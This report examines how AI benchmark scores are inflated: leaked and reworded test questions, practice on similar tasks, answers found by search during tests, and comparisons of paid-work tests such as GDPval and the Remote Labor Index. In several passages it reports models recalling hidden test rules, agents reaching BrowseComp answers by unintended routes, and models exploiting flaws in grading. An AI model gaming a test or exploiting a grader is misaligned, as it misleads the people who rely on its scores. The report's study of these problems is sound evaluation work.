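The formula assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the others, and that seeing them doesn't help with the others. The second assumption is often false. The formula is also hard to use in practice because people outside the company rarely know c.

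### Copied questions

Exact copies of test questions often get into training data by accident. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and other datasets. Developers who collect text from the web then collect the test too. Some developers may also cheat by adding test questions on purpose to climb a leaderboard, which *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists among the common routes. An accidental leak isn't cheating, although it comes close if the developer discovers it and advertises the score anyway. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

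The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 and that became a standard measure of coding ability. Each task is a real problem from one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

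The first was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests rejected correct fixes, for example because they required a function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that weren't in the description. If no model could pass the faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

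The second was leaks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID number and returned the new code with the correct line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed some, but OpenAI used another model to check for that.

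Leaks help most on faulty tasks. If a task requires a function name that it doesn't mention, a programmer can't guess the name, but a model that has seen the original fix may remember it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included a detail from the project's later release notes. Those 31 tasks account for about six percentage points, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. The model may not have solved all of them from memory, and OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how much leaks had raised any model's total score.

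OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer leaks and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best models had scored 80.3%, more than the roughly 70% of tasks it considered sound. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete fixes could pass.

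There is more direct evidence of copying in newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four Chinese base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers, although none of this was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced four programming problems in their original order, including a typing error ("examble").

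The researchers then rescored 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong. The average fell by 1.5 points for DeepSeek's model and 1.3 for Tencent's, but by 5.0 for Xiaomi's and 16.6 for ERNIE, which dropped from first place to last.

These drops overstate what the models gained from the recited questions, because the rescoring assumes that a model would have got every one of them wrong without the leak. The formula gives another estimate. Dividing the rescored result by the share of questions that the model did not recite gives a, its score on the rest of the test. For ERNIE, on tests of programming (HumanEval), elementary science (OpenBookQA) and school maths (GSM8K), the results are:

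| Test | Questions recited | Reported score | Score with recited questions counted wrong | Score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |

On GSM8K, ERNIE scored only about five points lower on the questions it did not recite than on the whole test, whereas the rescoring lowered its score by 74 points. But five points may underestimate the effect of leaked questions, because a model can have trained on a question without reciting it. On HumanEval, only six problems are left to compare. The copying is beyond reasonable doubt, but its effect on the scores is still uncertain.

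Hidden marking rules can leak too. The same researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody in the style of Bach. Its answer included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. Many music textbooks give ranges for choir voices, so this example is not conclusive. But hidden rules also appeared in the model's output while it was solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites a more convincing earlier experiment, in which researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

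### Reworded questions

Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data, but a filter that looks for exact copies misses other versions of the same question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data among what can remain. Training on such material can raise scores a lot. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test questions raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level on the test.

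Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such material in Olmo 3's published training data. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. For instance, one test problem is to write a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the problems in a set from programming contests. No single standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

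They then measured the effect on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, which had no duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. They took half of its 250 questions and wrote four variants of each. These 500 variants replaced 500 of the 10,000 examples used to train three models. They compared these models with copies trained on clean data. On the other half of the test, which had no variants in the training data, the contaminated models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher.

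So a leak can also raise a, the score on the questions that did not leak. When that happens, comparing leaked questions with the rest, as in the ERNIE table, understates the inflation. The result for Olmo is the weakest of the three, because much of the gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. The variants also made up 5% of the training examples, which is a lot for one test.

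Spiesberger and colleagues think most contamination of this kind is accidental. The web has so much text about programming that some of it is bound to contain solutions to the same problems as a programming test. But a developer who rewrites test questions to get them past a filter is cheating as much as one who copies them.

A test can be compromised even if its questions have been kept private. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical test written from published case reports. If the reports are in the training data, a model can recall the diagnosis instead of working it out. The same could happen with the legal tasks that Han and colleagues built from Chinese court judgments, if those judgments were in the training data. Tests of expert work are especially vulnerable to this problem because test-writers often need a published source to establish the correct answer.

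### Practice on similar tasks

A model can also improve its score by practising the kind of task in a test, even if it never sees any version of the test's questions. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared two models built on LLaMA. One had 33 examples of a reasoning task in its extra training data and beat LLaMA by 10.6% on that task. The other had none and beat LLaMA by 3.1%. The two models differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

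A much larger study, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. It looked as if developers had found better ways to train models.

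The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gap between them shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The newer models' advantage seems to have come mostly from having already practised.

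Leaked questions could have produced a similar gap, so the researchers also changed the format of two other tests. Normally the model sees no list of options in these tests, and researchers check which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Newer models had no real advantage in that format, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers turned the same questions into multiple choice. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. The researchers made the opposite change to MMLU, and the newer models' lead almost disappeared once the options were no longer listed.

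The newer models were therefore better at multiple choice, but did not necessarily know more. That is a problem for a definition of AGI based on professional exams, since exams such as the US bar exam rely heavily on multiple choice. However, the models tested were mostly small and are now old, and a format that gave them trouble may make little difference to today's best models.

Practice of this kind is ordinary training. Developers want models that can answer questions, so they train them on questions and answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say this practice is "not a malpractice".

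### Answers looked up during the test

AI agents that can search the web may find the answers while taking a test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this on six medical tests, mainly with the agent Tongyi Deep Research. They distinguished between searches that found pages about the test, pages with the question, and pages with both the question and the answer. Old exam questions were the most exposed. On MedMCQA, the agent found pages with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions.

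It got more than 95% of those questions right and 87.3% of the whole test. The formula implies that it got about 85% of the other questions right, so finding the answers added between two and three points. The same agent scored 72.5% without web search, so most of the benefit of searching probably came from finding useful medical information. Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% across the tests.

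Anthropic found even less inflation in one of its own results. A team of agents scored 86.81% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which documents the model's tests. Anthropic then improved its check and found that the agents had reached 11 answers in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right, so the score fell only to 86.57%. Anthropic was checking its own model, but the result fits the formula, because few questions had leaked and the model could answer most of those anyway.

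If an agent's score on a medical test depends on finding the answer key online, the score is weak evidence that it can do medical work, because a doctor can't look up the answer key for a new patient. The agent is not obviously cheating, since it is using its search tool as a doctor might use a reference book. Testers should therefore block pages that contain the answers, or cut off the web entirely if the task doesn't need it. Even that may not be enough in programming tests, where the project's own version history sometimes contains the later fix.

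Test-writers can't rule out this route in advance, because it depends on which tools an agent has and what it does with them in a particular run. Angulo and colleagues therefore want each published score to come with a record of how the testers dealt with contamination. They had two people check 41 model releases and evaluation papers against their classification of routes, and no document covered all of them. The two often disagreed, so the more detailed results are not very reliable.

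### How testers look for leaks

The simplest check for leaked questions is to search the training data for strings of words from the test, often 13 in a row. This can miss paraphrased questions, and it also raises false alarms. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) notes that two texts can share 13 words because they use the same template or standard instructions. Some developers now also check for similar meanings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-copies and similar meanings. However, these checks need the training data, which most leading companies keep secret.

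Test-writers can put a unique random string, known as a canary, in every file of a test. Developers can then exclude any document that contains it from their training data, and a model that can complete the string has probably been trained on the files. OpenAI recommends filtering by canary strings and putting test files behind passwords. But someone who posts a question on a forum is unlikely to copy the canary with it, and canaries keep a test out of training data only if developers filter for them.

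Testers can detect a leaked test by checking whether a model has memorised the order of its questions. That order is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the test file should have no preference for it. Testers measure how probable the model finds the questions in their original order, then shuffle them many times and compare. If the original order is consistently more probable, the model has almost certainly seen the file. ERNIE's recitations are an extreme case of this memorisation. The method gives few false alarms, but it misses questions that reached the model one at a time or in a different order, and it doesn't measure how much the leak raised the score. It also usually requires the model's internal probabilities, which companies may not provide.

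Another memory test hides one of the options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models filled in the correct option much less often on newly generated questions than on established tests. They still sometimes got it right on the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove a leak. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls such outside probes "noisy and contested".

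Testers can compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training data ended, as Liu and colleagues did with the Japanese exams, but the questions may also differ in other ways. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's forecasts had a success rate of 74.4% for the earlier period and 72.8% for the later one. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −5.3 to +8.5 points, so the result is compatible with no inflation or with enough to carry a model over a threshold. The researchers also warn that the periods differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, and that a company's stated cutoff doesn't show exactly what the training data contained.

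The most direct method is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with similar numbers of steps and answers of similar size. To check the match, the researchers asked people to pick the one new problem out of a set of five. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. They also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes.

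Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models that did worse had learned some maths. For example, Phi-2, a small model, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaks explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the old questions tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned fairly low probability to the old questions, so its developers may have trained it on similar problems instead. Developers can also cause a drop by choosing whichever version of a model scores best on the old test.

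Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models' scores may have held up because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. By the formula, a leak adds almost nothing to a score once a is close to m.

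That reassurance applies only to tests that the models find easy. In a more recent parallel test, MaxxBench, researchers made small changes to 89 programming tasks and updated the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so inflation may not explain the whole drop. If it explains even half, these models' scores on the original tasks are six to eight points too high.

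A parallel test is expensive to write and can leak like the original once it is public, which is why the researchers kept GSM1k private at first. It can also miss the effect of practice, because a model trained heavily on one kind of problem will do well on new problems of the same kind.

### When practice teaches the work

Hardly anyone would defend training on leaked answers, but people disagree about whether training on similar tasks is a problem. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to training at altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare. The researchers doubt that anyone could detect or forbid the equivalent in AI, and propose giving every model the same practice before a test.

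Training for the test is easier to defend under an economic definition of AGI. If a test includes tax returns and a developer trains its model on thousands of other tax returns, the model may well get better at doing them. People pay for that work, and the definition doesn't depend on how the model learned to do it. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a version of this argument, that if developers can include all common tasks in training, it may not matter much in practice that models are poor at unfamiliar ones.

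Training for a test may not improve performance beyond that test. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, training Olmo on variants of the MuSR questions did little to improve its score on a related test about detective stories. This is weak evidence, because Olmo's score on that test was close to chance from the start. But training on variants of MBPP programming problems raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so it seems to have taught the model some programming.

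Both sides can be partly right, because a test covers only a sample of the work. Imagine an economy with 100 equally valuable kinds of task, and a test that includes ten of them. A model can do 40% of the work of every kind. Its developer then trains it on the ten kinds in the test until it can do 80% of each. If the training doesn't improve its work on the other 90 kinds, the model scores 80% on the test but can do only 44% of the work in the economy. The training made the model more useful, but the model now passes a 50% threshold that it should fail. If the other 90 kinds improve just as much, the model can do 80% of the work in the economy and its score is accurate.

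The dispute is therefore largely about how far practice carries over to new tasks, which researchers can measure. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience of business tasks, gives them five practice tasks and five different test tasks in the same simulated business. Its designers decide beforehand which lessons should carry over and what will change in the test. If the practice tasks demonstrated the test procedure, a better score might only mean that the agent had reused a template.

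Giving every model the same practice makes comparisons between them fairer, but it would not settle whether any of them has reached AGI. Practice can push all of their scores towards the threshold, even on tasks that represent work nobody has trained them to do. A better safeguard is to keep developers from knowing which kinds of work the test will sample. In the example, a developer that didn't know which ten kinds to expect would have to improve its model on all 100 to be sure of scoring 80%.

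## How are tests of paid work built, and what have they found?

Even if nobody leaks a test or trains for it, the result depends heavily on which work the test includes. In February 2026, the best AI systems scored 74% on one test of paid work, GDPval, and 4% on another, the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare an AI system's work with a professional's, but their designers chose very different work and set different standards for it.

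### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval from the top down, starting with the US economy and ending with single tasks. *GDPval* describes the steps:

1. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP.
2. In each sector, it ranked the mainly digital occupations by total wages and kept about five, which gave 44 in all. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o model did the sorting.
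3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished piece of work by a professional.
4. Other experts reviewed each task, five times on average, and the writers revised it between reviews.

The result was 1,320 tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet while following World Health Organization standards. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of the tasks. *DAYJOB* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert graders rated 89% of those as well specified.

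Ranking by total wages favours occupations that employ many people as well as those that pay well. The 44 occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 154 million US jobs in May 2024, with average pay of about $68,000, or roughly $10.5 trillion in total wages. GDPval's occupations therefore account for a little under 30% of wages, so an AI that could do all of their work and nothing else would fall well short of "most".

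Even within those occupations, GDPval leaves out physical tasks and tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software or handling personal data.

Experts in the same occupation grade the work by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work. One comparison takes more than an hour. For its first results, published in 2025, OpenAI had each model do every public task three times and had three experts grade each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

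The main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models in that first test, at 47.6%. It did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy.

By February 2026 the top score was 74%, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 Pro earned that score by winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. This is better than parity on these tasks, because two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each win 43%, for a win-or-tie rate of 57%.

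OpenAI's charter also leaves open how to treat ties. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting scored 71%, from 50% wins and 21% ties. The charter requires systems to "outperform" humans, and a tie doesn't do that, so on a strict reading the model's score is only 50%. Brand and Burnham still prefer to count ties, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work.

The first results come entirely from the 220 public tasks. Developers could therefore practise on the same requests used for scoring, although OpenAI didn't publish the professionals' answers with them. OpenAI kept the other 1,100 tasks from the public and other developers, but these held-out tasks didn't count towards the scores.

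Some tasks have also become easier with time, because the AI can search the web for what has happened since. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a moment that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if those months were still to come.

By late October OpenAI had not reported a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026). If the trend up to February had continued, Astra would probably have scored well above 74%.

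### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index mostly uses work that clients have already paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They removed categories that involve physical labour, take a long time to judge (such as improving a website's search ranking) or are hard to inspect in a web browser. The finished test covers 23 of the remaining 43 categories and excludes projects that require dealing with a client.

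The researchers then hired 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work, for an average of $41 each. Most of the final 240 projects came from this group. The researchers commissioned the rest or found them online and got permission to use them. Only ten projects are public.

Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Many of the projects are visual or audio. One is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

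The freelancers reported an average of 28.9 hours and $633 per project, or about $22 an hour. Half the projects cost $200 or less. Long projects are not necessarily valuable, and Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average project.

Graders, who know which work is the AI's, compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still look unprofessional. The automation rate, this test's version of the win-or-tie rate, is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

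Three people judge each project and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's public leaderboard, reports 94.4% agreement among graders. But graders who reject almost every project will nearly always agree. Two graders who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The figure will be better evidence of reliable grading if it stays this high now that AI passes a large share of the projects.

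The automation rate counts a $50 logo as much as a $10,000 animation. Mazeika and colleagues also measured "dollars earned", the total that clients paid for the projects the AI completed successfully. This is closer to the charter's phrase "economically valuable". The two measures could differ widely because the average price is more than three times the median, so a small number of expensive projects make up much of the total. An AI could complete half of the projects and earn far less than half of the money.

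### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The top score on the Remote Labor Index has risen very quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The project counts are calculated from the percentages. Scale Labs says the scores are based on the 230 private projects, but the percentages fit a total of 240, so the ten public projects seem to count too. Claude Opus 4.8's 8.33% is 20 out of 240, but no whole number out of 230 gives that percentage. The public projects could have mattered when the best system passed six projects, but they matter much less now that the best passes 99.

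In the first round of tests, the AI often failed in basic ways. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6% of the failures it analysed and missing or unfinished work in 35.7%. Some files were corrupt or empty. The successes were mostly in audio, simple images, report writing and finding data.

Two figures for Claude Fable 5 appeared in July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that graders had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model, and gave a success rate of 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 successes. Both Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now give 15.8%, which is the figure to use. That equals 38 out of 240, so it is likely that access returned and Fable 5 passed three of the remaining 22 projects.

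Part of the rise to 15.8% may come from a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, files, instructions and repeated attempts. The earliest tests gave models an hour per project and, according to Brand and Burnham, little of the relevant software. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional programs. It had also added a second AI agent, which criticised the work as a demanding client would until that agent accepted the work or the money ran out.

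Better models probably account for more of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, even though the testers had already improved the software and extended the time limit. In July, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also had the new scaffold, and scored 6.3% and 8.3%. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. The Center for AI Safety set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more to run and would otherwise have left more projects unfinished.

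That budget also matters if an economic definition of AGI includes cost. On a typical $200 project, an AI that spent the full $150 would save the client only a quarter of the price, not counting the cost of checking its work.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored nearly twice as high as the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 21.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, and the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%.

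Anthropic doesn't say in its table who graded Fable 5.2's work. This matters because the Center for AI Safety found that an AI judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, almost three times the score from human graders. If people graded Fable 5.2's work, as the test's rules require, it can do about two in five of these projects to a professional standard. A year earlier, the best system could do one in forty.

### APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

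*APEX-Agents* (2026) covers a much narrower set of jobs. The company Mercor had investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers write 480 tasks set in 33 simulated workplaces. The AI has to find what it needs among a project's files, many of which are irrelevant. In one task, it must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, and the files include some about another client and other countries' laws.

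The tasks take people about two hours, and around 90% of them ask for a written answer. An AI model grades each answer against a list of criteria. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion (*Is Bash All You Need?*, 2026). The best system passed 24.0% of the tasks at launch in January 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 30% in February.

Those low scores are hard to interpret because the test's designers used AI models to help make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. If designers keep the tasks that models fail and drop the ones they pass, a score of 30% doesn't mean that AI can do 30% of a consultant's work, and the true share could be much higher. Difficult tasks are useful for comparing models, but a test of whether AI can do "most" work also needs a representative sample of easy tasks.

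*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, collected with the help of more than 250 experts. It leaves out industries whose main work isn't digital. Many of the tasks are past projects that took the experts days or weeks. Only 150 are public. The researchers plan to release some private tasks from time to time and retire old public ones, so that developers can't prepare for a fixed set.

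The researchers wanted tasks whose results software could check. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", since no single answer is correct. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. However, designing a new game is probably closer to what a client would pay for.

GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold led the June 2026 leaderboard, passing 24.0% of the tasks, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Sun and colleagues found an average pass rate below 1% on the hardest of three levels. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed the test among Astra's state-of-the-art results, so the 24.0% figure is out of date.

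The results depend heavily on the scoring rule. The system that passed 24.0% of the tasks had an average score of 42.8%, because it received partial credit for many tasks that it didn't pass. An employer might find a report that is 80% right very useful or might have to redo it completely, and we can't tell from either number which is more common.

### What the spread means

The table compares the four tests. The scores have different dates, so it doesn't rank the tests by difficulty.

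| Test | Source of tasks | Share public | Human time per task | Grader | Top score and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts, based on their own work | 220 of 1,320 (17%) | 7 hours on average | Experts comparing unlabelled work | 74%, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | 10 of 240 (4%) | 29 hours on average | People judging as a client would | 41.3%, November 2026 |
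| APEX-Agents | Professionals in three fields | All 480 | 2 hours on average | AI model with a list of criteria | 30%, February 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects and commissioned tasks | 150 of 1,490 (10%) | Often days or weeks | Automatic checks | 24.0%, June 2026 |

The top scores in February, 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, came from different models. That doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 scored 71% on the first test and 2.5% on the second, although it ran at a lower effort setting on the second.

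The Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on the longer projects in the index than on the shorter ones. Project length therefore probably doesn't explain the difference in results, even though the average freelance project takes about four times as long as a GDPval task. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, yet couldn't do some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music.

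The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which language models are good at, while the index has more design, video and audio work. The scaffold probably limited the models too. For example, models tested for the index used a Linux computer, which can't run Photoshop.

So in February, AI would have met a definition with a 50% threshold if tested on GDPval, but not if tested on the Remote Labor Index. Without leaking a question or inflating a score, OpenAI could have cited GDPval to argue that AI had passed, and Microsoft, which then stood to lose from an early finding of AGI, could have cited the Remote Labor Index to argue that it had not.

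Combining the tests would only move the argument to their weights. Suppose a definition counted GDPval as a share w of the total and the Remote Labor Index as the rest. With February's scores, AI would reach 50% if

74w + 4(1 − w) ≥ 50

which requires w to be at least 66%. With the index at 41.3% and GDPval still at 74%, w would need to be only 27%. Someone who thought the two kinds of work equally important would have said no in February and yes in November.

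Official wage data could help set the weights, but most work has no benchmark score to weight. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations. Only 208 of the 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions, including 12 of the 89 kinds of healthcare practitioner. The benchmarks covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks that make up all 923 occupations, or about 5%.

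## How can scores be raised when the tasks stay secret?

Keeping tasks secret, as the Remote Labor Index does with all but ten of its projects, helps protect a test against leaked answers. But a developer can still raise scores by learning what graders like, submitting whichever version of a model scores best, or giving the model more time and better tools. The model itself may also exploit a flaw in the grading.

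### Pleasing the grader

Graders often disagree about the same piece of work. *GDPval* scored each pair of verdicts as full agreement if they matched, half if only one was a tie, and zero if they picked opposite winners. By this measure, human experts averaged 71% agreement with one another. Two graders picking winners by coin toss would have averaged 50%. OpenAI's automated grader averaged 66% agreement with the experts.

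Disagreement between graders doesn't raise scores by itself, because random errors mostly cancel out over 220 tasks. When OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's work. But the review covered only losses, and new graders would probably have reversed some of GPT-5's wins too.

Preferences that graders share are a bigger problem, because a developer can cater to them. Graders may also guess who did the work from its style. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames, but its own models often used em dashes, and Claude often wrote in the first person. A grader who recognises AI work might score it more harshly or more generously.

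An automated grader is easier to exploit than a human one because it costs little to use. OpenAI made its grader available to the public, so a developer could submit thousands of drafts for the public tasks, learn what the grader rewards and train a model to produce it on the secret tasks. The grader is a version of GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI notes that models often favour their own answers, although lower agreement doesn't show whether the grader scored that work too high or too low. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge scored too high, giving GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did.

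OpenAI also tested how much GPT-5 could gain from general advice. GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors. OpenAI therefore wrote a prompt, with no mention of any particular task, telling it to turn its documents into images, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and check that it had delivered everything requested. The share of runs in which GPT-5 looked at its own work rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points, enough to take a model from 47% to 52%.

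Most of this looks like better work rather than gaming. A client would have good reason to complain about a PDF full of black squares, and an employer could give GPT-5 the same prompt. A few of the instructions were specific to the test. For example, the prompt told GPT-5 not to link to its files, because the interface for viewing the work didn't support links.

Better formatting becomes gaming when it raises the grade without helping whoever uses the work. Suppose a model prepares a price quote with the wrong total. A neater layout might persuade a grader to prefer it, but the company would still lose money on the order. Brand and Burnham say they don't know what testers do to make graders judge the work as paying customers would, instead of by its appearance.

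Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, is a clearer case of pleasing the grader. Visitors type any request they like, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak. They then compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. But Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, according to The Decoder, and the ordinary version did much worse.

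In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can gain from training on Arena data. When they raised the share of this data in a model's extra training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training did little for other tasks. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

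### Submitting the luckiest version

Developers usually have several versions of a new model to choose from. If they pick the one with the highest test score, that score probably reflects luck as well as ability.

Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions, each with a true score of 48%, and tests them on 220 tasks that each version either passes or fails. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

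√(0.48 × 0.52 / 220) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best version will score about 48 + 1.54 × 3.4 = 53%. A single version would have about a 30% chance of reaching a threshold of 50%. With ten versions, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 97%.

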